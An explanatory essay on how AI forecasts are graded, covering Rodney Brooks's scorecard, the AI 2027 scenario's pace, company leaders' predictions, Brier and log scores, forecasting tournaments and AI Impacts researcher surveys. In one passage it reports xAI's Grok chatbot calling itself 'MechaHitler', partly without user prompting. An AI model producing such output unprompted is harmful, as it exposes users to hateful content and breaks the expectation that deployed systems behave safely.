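Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he gave a year before which something would not happen; for others, he gave a year by which it would. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but that "overall I was a little too optimistic".

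For example, he had expected a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, built on ideas already in print. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. That is generous, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning. He was stricter about his forecast that there would be products by 2025 with conversational agents that keep track of long-term context. He marked it as too optimistic because he didn't think that chatbots remembered well enough, though someone more impressed by chatbots might have counted it as correct.

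His latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, followed in July 2026. In it, he graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Among those he called correct were two predictions that, before 2028, robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks or carry parcels through the front door. He conceded that he had been too optimistic in expecting suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, none of them due before 2030.

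A "no earlier than" prediction is right if the event doesn't happen before the given date, however long it takes after that. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. The share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he marks the prediction correct, though he adds that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". He says the same about his dates for people on Mars, and still expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. His high score is good evidence that the events he was sceptical about did not come early, but poor evidence that he knows when they will come. Dated forecasts of AGI have the reverse problem, because so far they can fail only by being too early.

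Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but differ from what people had promised. He puts driverless taxis in it because remote staff still help the cars. The distinction is reasonable, but a sceptic could use it to explain away almost any success. Brooks himself says he wants to claim accuracy in such cases. To his credit, he relaxed the definition for one taxi prediction so that cars with remote help would count against him, and he still expects to be right.

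### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI automating coding and then AI research, and far surpassing people by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the part that covered 2025. For quantities, it estimates a "pace of progress" instead of counting hits and misses. The pace is 1 if the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast.

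In the scenario, for example, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario also had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored only 74.5%.

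Overall, the authors put the pace at about 65%. They averaged within categories first because seven of their fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which they thought was a weaker measure of progress than the models' abilities. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75%, and the median 84%. Both methods are defensible, and the choice changes the result by ten to twenty percentage points.

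In one case, it was unclear what AI 2027 had predicted. METR estimates the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that AI models complete 80% of the time. That length was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model in which AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027. But the published graph contained an error and showed a faster curve, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. A strict grader should use the published curve, because it was the only one readers saw in April 2025, while someone interested in whether the forecasting model was sound should use the curve from the model run.

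The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They acknowledge that some were easy because they were already true when the scenario came out. Other judgments depended on how a word was read. The authors had written that companies would "frequently" update their models, and they counted faster releases as confirmation. One reader had taken the word to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave them a B or B-minus. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots behaved alarmingly without encouragement from users. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this behaviour but not all of it, so the authors judged the outcome unclear.

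The AI Futures Project later put the overall pace at about 75%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a further update in which the group gave a range of 70–90%. Revenue has moved furthest ahead of the scenario. By Todd's account, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

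These differences matter because the authors use the pace to adjust their dates. The scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those become 32 and 51 months, which moves the leap to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90% it would run from about March 2027 to May 2028. (The authors themselves expect later dates than this sum gives, because they think that growth in computing power will slow.)

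A pace slower than the scenario's was to be expected, because *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. In the scenario, an AI better than the best human coders arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of forecasts and verdicts, gives the authors' rough median at the time as 2028, which is 33 to 44 months after publication. If events had exactly followed that median, they would have moved at 52% to 70% of the scenario's pace, so 65% is close to what the authors should have expected. They still pushed their dates back during 2025, partly because they decided that AI had been speeding up research less than they had thought.

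*Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), written by an outsider, grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is weaker than "true" because a trend can still change before the deadline. The grader stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to defend a grade after the facts have changed.

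### What company leaders promised

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor rates this "mostly false", but cautions that the claim is hard to grade because AI is far better at some things than others. AI could already beat any individual at some tasks, but it still failed at others that most people manage. If the phrase means smarter in general, Musk was wrong. In 2025 he predicted "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", for that year or else "next year for sure". This forecast is more clearly defined and more confident than the first, and its deadline is the end of 2026.

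Sam Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This forecast could almost never be judged false, because "may" allows for nothing to happen and "the first AI agents" could be only a handful. On a stricter reading, the record for 2025 is mixed. The AI Futures Project found that agents for everyday errands struggled to gain users, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year by September. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of the year. The forecast deserves half credit because agents had joined some software teams, but none of this shows a material change in what companies in general produced.

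Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much more specific forecast in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), he also said that AI would write essentially all code within a year. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. Taylor and Intelligibberish both judge that the first prediction did not come true by its deadline.

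Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

| Reading of Amodei's claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 90% of everybody's code by September 2025 | False |
| 90% of Anthropic's merged code by September 2025 | Very probably false, since Anthropic claimed only "over 80%" eight months later |
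| 90% of Anthropic's merged code, with half credit for a near miss that came late | Partial |
| Most of the code at a leading AI company by mid-2026 | True, if Anthropic's count is right |

The last reading is probably what a reader in March 2025 most needed to know, though it is not what Amodei said. Someone who dismissed the claim as hype would have been right about September but badly wrong about where things were heading at Anthropic. Anthropic is also an unusual case, because it makes the tool, and its staff have strong reasons to use it.

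Even a correct percentage can mislead. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 lines a month and then starts using an AI that writes another 9,000. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes as much as before. This is what Taylor means when she calls the claim "false in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Mark Zuckerberg made a better-specified forecast in 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own work on coding agents, and he excluded autocomplete, the easiest way to count code as written by AI.

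### Can a reader simply add a delay?

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. He thinks leaders were the main group that was too optimistic about the past 18 months, though they were only slightly too optimistic.

Amodei's forecast is the best test of Todd's rule because it allowed six months at most. The rule gives a window from September 2025 to September 2026. By month 14, the AI-written share of Anthropic's own code had passed 80%, so the rule looks about right if Amodei meant Anthropic, though the published figure does not show that the share ever reached 90%. If he meant everybody's code, a figure from one company cannot show that either his forecast or the rule was right.

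Another case fits the rule better, although it comes from a former leader. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd dates this forecast to July 2025 and notes that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Checking the solution could take years. If it holds up, it came about two months after Schmidt's deadline on the strictest reading, and many people would say his forecast was right.

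Musk's claim about 2025 is not yet a test of the rule, because he allowed at least a year and three times that long has not passed. Altman's claim was too vague to be a test. That leaves one borderline case and one apparent success. The rule's window is also wide, with its far end three times as far away as its near end, and Todd drew up the rule after seeing what had happened. The rule is a sensible first guess for claims about the next few months, but little evidence supports it so far.

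Most of the forecasts for 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI, which seems to conflict with Todd's result. But she collected notable statements, and she points out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd compared leaders with expert panels and the public, who answered set questions. Both results could hold if people who volunteer bold predictions give dates that are too early, while most others give dates that are too late.

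The rule is hardest to apply to AGI, because it doesn't specify whether the error is a fixed delay or a multiple of the stated wait. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. A delay of up to a year would move that to the end of 2028 at the latest, while a wait up to three times as long as he stated could move it to late 2033.

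## Scoring probabilities, and what forecasting tournaments found

Marking forecasts as hits or misses works badly for probabilities, because someone who gave 99% to an event that didn't happen deserves a worse mark than someone who gave it 70%. Forecasting tournaments therefore use scoring rules, formulas that calculate a score from the stated probability and the outcome. These tournaments offer some of the best evidence on how well people predict AI developments a few months to three years ahead, although the questions are few and many of them overlap.

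### Two scoring rules

The Brier score and the log score are the most common scoring rules, and lower is better for both. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

> Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
>
> Log score = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

A forecaster who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Her log score, which uses the natural logarithm (ln), is 0.36 if it happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. If she says 50%, she gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69 either way.

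The square in the Brier formula gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If her penalty were the distance between her stated probability and the outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. With the square, she expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call the Brier and log scores "proper" because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

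Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 40% every time. Another says 70% for 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has told people much more about which events to expect. This gives her a better average Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24 for the first.

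A score also means little without a baseline, because some questions are much easier than others. Anyone can get a Brier score of 0.01 by giving a 10% chance to each of a long list of wars that never start. To show skill, a forecaster has to beat a mechanical forecast, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue", on the same questions.

Beating a simple baseline can be surprisingly hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box office takings. But the article argues that these gains are larger than they sound. In sports, the market's gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from adding the teams' past results to a model based only on which team was playing at home. So a small improvement over a good baseline can reflect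 real skill.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged an early contest with prizes for forecasting the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. For June 2022, the forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model reached 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but slightly too high for a test of how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them.

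In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Over four months, they made, discussed and revised forecasts, with incentives for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

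By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
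| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. For the three benchmarks, the figures presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a result in the top 10% of her range about one time in ten, so a single figure of 9.3% would be unremarkable.

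### How bad was the Olympiad forecast?

The two scoring rules give different impressions of the gap between the groups on the Olympiad question:

| Rule | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.12 |
| Log score | −ln(0.023) = 3.77 | −ln(0.086) = 2.45 | 1.32 |

A Brier score can't be worse than 1, and both groups were close to that limit. The gap of 0.12 between them is about the same as the gap between forecasts of 50% and 39% for the same event. The log score has no upper limit, and the gap between two forecasts depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', so their log scores differ as much as those for forecasts of 50% and 13%.

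The better score to use depends on what the forecast is for. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event may treat a 1 in 12 chance very differently from a 1 in 43 chance, which is a reason to use the log score. But one confident mistake can dominate a forecaster's average log score, and anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. The Brier score is therefore safer for comparing people over a mixed set of questions.

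A comparison based only on the date when AI reached gold also favours earlier predictions, even those that were far too early. A person who was certain in 2022 that AI would win gold by 2023 would have given 100% to "gold by July 2025" and received a perfect score. Scoring the forecasts at several dates chosen beforehand is fairer because it also penalises this person for being wrong about 2023 and 2024. That probably wouldn't change the order of the two groups. If the experts had given gold a 3% chance by the end of 2024 and the superforecasters 1%, the superforecasters' advantage on that date would be less than 0.001 under the Brier rule.

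### Why four questions are not four tests

The experts gave all four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions had been independent, this would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. The factors multiply to about 65, so a person who had thought the two groups equally reliable on AI would then have had reason to favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

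But all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models would improve after 2022, and two of them concerned competition mathematics. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have got all four wrong for the same reason. If the four outcomes had to occur together or not at all, they would count as one question, and the odds would be somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The right figure lies between those odds and the odds for four independent questions. I can't say exactly where, so the safest reading is that the experts did better on one large surprise.

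### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, despite their poor results on AI, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the domain experts over the whole set of questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

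One reason for the tie is that the experts expected too much from climate technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts predicted faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress, although the experts in the two fields were different people.

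Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Losing to "no change" on such questions is a weaker sign of poor forecasting than it seems. Suppose that 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time will beat one who correctly said 5%. Over many such lists, the forecaster who said 5% would do better.

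Forecasting "no change" also works much less well for AI benchmarks than for nuclear weapons. On the Olympiad question, that forecast would have been no gold medal, which is close to what the superforecasters predicted. The trend is a better starting point for forecasting next year's benchmark scores.

Combining forecasts helped a great deal. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. A simple example shows why this tends to happen. If one person gives an event 20% and another gives it 60%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the midpoint forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the midpoint scores 0.16. Either way, the midpoint does better than the two people's average score, though not better than the more accurate person.

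There was weak evidence that the median forecasts were more accurate than predicting "no change", and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. A median cannot correct a mistake that most forecasters share, so combining the forecasts about AI could not make them accurate.

### What the expert panel has got wrong since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and answers new questions every month. It has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Some of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% of an earlier tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency, and others earned the title in contests run by the company Good Judgment.

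Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with events in October 2026. His figures and the institute's own give this picture:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
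| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
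| Share of work tasks done with AI, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecasts were far too low. Todd expected 97% in 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the old version marked some correct answers wrong, the same model would score higher on the new one. But the 40% score came before the update and already exceeded Todd's forecast for a year later.

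The LiveCodeBench Pro result depends on which problems one counts, and the panel's question covered only the hard ones. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reported that the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, nearly five years earlier than the median expert had expected that score.

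Todd instead says that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025, but does not name the set of problems. He may have used the score for the medium problems by mistake, or he may be citing a different result on hard problems, since eight correct answers out of 15 would round to 53%. The institute's 33% is the safer figure because it clearly matches the panel's question. It is enough to show that the median expert's forecast and Todd's forecast of 23% were both too low.

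Even so, the 33% score is less precise than it looks. A reader's comment under the institute's post says the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could change the score a lot.

The forecasts for the 80% time horizon were less clearly wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, so the experts expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this was already near the median forecasts, with more than seven months left. To reach 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have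 had to double about every seven months, while Todd's own forecast of six hours implied doubling about every four months.

The typical forecast was for almost no growth in the use of AI at work. Generative AI already assisted about 4.1% of American working hours in November 2024, and the typical forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%. The error was only 1.7 percentage points, but the forecasters missed most of the change.

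Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also thought too much in percentage points. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark has doubled its score, and he now thinks a similar step from 10% would lead to 20%, rather than the 12% he would once have expected.

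### Which forecasts were too high or about right?

Todd's comparison may make the panel look more pessimistic than a complete count would. Four of the five questions in the table are due at the end of 2026. A record score can only rise, so by October it could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Todd's own forecast for revenue from the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

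A survey by the publication AI Digest avoids this problem because all its questions were due at the end of 2025. It had 421 respondents, mostly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
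| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
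| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

These forecasters expected fast progress but still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

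The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI says the forecasters were right about the first two. But the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% each time. Being on the right side of 50% is a low standard, though three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

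Forecasts of wider economic effects have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says none has appeared. They deserve credit for not assuming that better benchmark scores would quickly change the economy, but a correct forecast of no change is little evidence of whether they can predict when such a change will come.

It is too early to score the longer forecasts about jobs. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected people with at most a year of experience to remain close to 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario,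 respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual GDP growth. At most one of the three scenarios will happen, so most of these forecasts will never be scored.

### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust about AGI?

The tournaments give little support for judging how reliable people's views about AGI are by how well they predicted benchmark scores. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

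Neither result proves that short-term skill is irrelevant. Many of the tournament's questions had nothing to do with AI, and there were so few questions that luck accounts for some of the differences between participants. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can also disagree about what they imply. One may think that a model that passes every programming test will soon be able to do most office work, while another thinks that the tests leave out most of what makes the work difficult.

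Superforecasters have mostly shown their skill over shorter periods than an AGI forecast covers. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The Olympiad result came almost three years after the tournament's forecasts became final, a much longer gap than 300 days.

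The superforecasters have also changed their minds since 2022. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Between mid-2025 and that survey, they raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their low forecasts in 2022 are therefore a poor reason to assume that their current ones are too low. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

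## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Participants in the 2022 tournament spent four months on their forecasts and were later scored on them. Surveys reach many more researchers but require much less work from each. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, the group led by Katja Grace, has run it four times with almost identical questions. It takes about 15 minutes, and nobody scores the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

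| Round | Researchers | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(For 2022, Grace and colleagues give 2060 in their journal paper, while Portfolio gives 2059.)

AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought before AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and is a poor guide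 to what they think now.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Both versions produce three points on each respondent's curve of probability over time.

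The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This gives a smooth curve, shaped by two adjustable numbers, that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. For each future year, they average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A survey's headline date may not match any respondent's own forecast. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 10%, 45% and 95% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so the survey's headline date is 2047, even though the first researcher thinks HLMI is very unlikely by then and the third is almost sure of it.

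In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts to see how much each of these steps matters. The wording of the questions and the way of combining the answers mattered far more than the curve fitting. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so it can distort individual answers. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that match all three points exactly.

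### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who were asked to name years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities by set years put it 34 years away. The headline date would have been about 2040 if the survey had used only the first wording, or about 2057 if it had used only the second.

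The raw answers show the same split. When respondents were asked how soon there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years. When they were asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Adamczewski found the same effect for a less distant event, machines that could do a retail salesperson's job. The median answer under one wording was "50% by 2043", but about 85% of respondents given the other wording chose an earlier date.

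Nobody knows which wording better captures what people believe. Asking about 40 years from now may make 40 years seem like a normal wait, and asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% may make the event seem inevitable. The published date is a compromise between the answers to the two wordings.

The wording can't explain why the date moved, since AI Impacts used both versions in every round. The 2023 round invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 therefore looks like a real change in researchers' opinions, and it is easier to trust than either date.

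### Two similar questions, 56 years apart

The latest round puts FAOL 56 years after HLMI, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts gives the two questions to different randomly chosen people, so individual respondents aren't contradicting themselves. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so averaging didn't create it. Among people in the 2023 round who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

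The earlier questions are a likelier cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that will be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen, so they reach the FAOL question with a hard-to-automate job in mind. People asked about HLMI get no such prompt, and many may picture a very capable computer rather than, say, a machine that can rewire an old house.

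If this is right, the FAOL respondents are answering more carefully. FAOL can't arrive until the hardest occupation can be automated, so that is the right occupation to think about. HLMI likewise can't arrive until AI can do the hardest task. The HLMI date would then be too early as an answer to the question AI Impacts asked, though it may still be a fair guess about when AI will do most things well.

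Some evidence does favor the shorter HLMI estimate. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answer (24 years) than to the FAOL answer (93 years). But this estimate is for one area at a time, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the typical one.

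The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, offers a less flattering explanation, that most respondents have no settled view. He compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more people supported "gays" serving in the military than supported "homosexuals" doing so. People without a firm opinion make one up when asked, and the wording influences their answer. Many of the respondents work on narrow problems such as computer vision, and may never have thought about when machines will do everything. This explanation fits the large effect of asking for a year or for a probability, and both it and the explanation from question order could be true.

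Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI, while one gave both. Reports can also get the definition wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes HLMI in this survey as carrying out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is much easier to meet than the survey's definition, which requires doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so a reader who trusted it would think researchers far more cautious than they are.

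### How to average people who disagree

Averaging probabilities is only one way to combine answers, and it largely ignores differences among very small probabilities. Adamczewski shows this with two forecasts of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first forecast were ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the average would fall only to 5.05%.

Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds. This method turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root (for two forecasts) and turns the result back into a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and the combined forecast is 3.2%. For 0.1% and 10%, it is 1.0%. The more extreme forecast now strongly affects the result, which is right only if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure.

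The method fails on this survey because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined forecast zero regardless of the other answers. Averaging the years doesn't work either, because a few people entered enormous numbers, which raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

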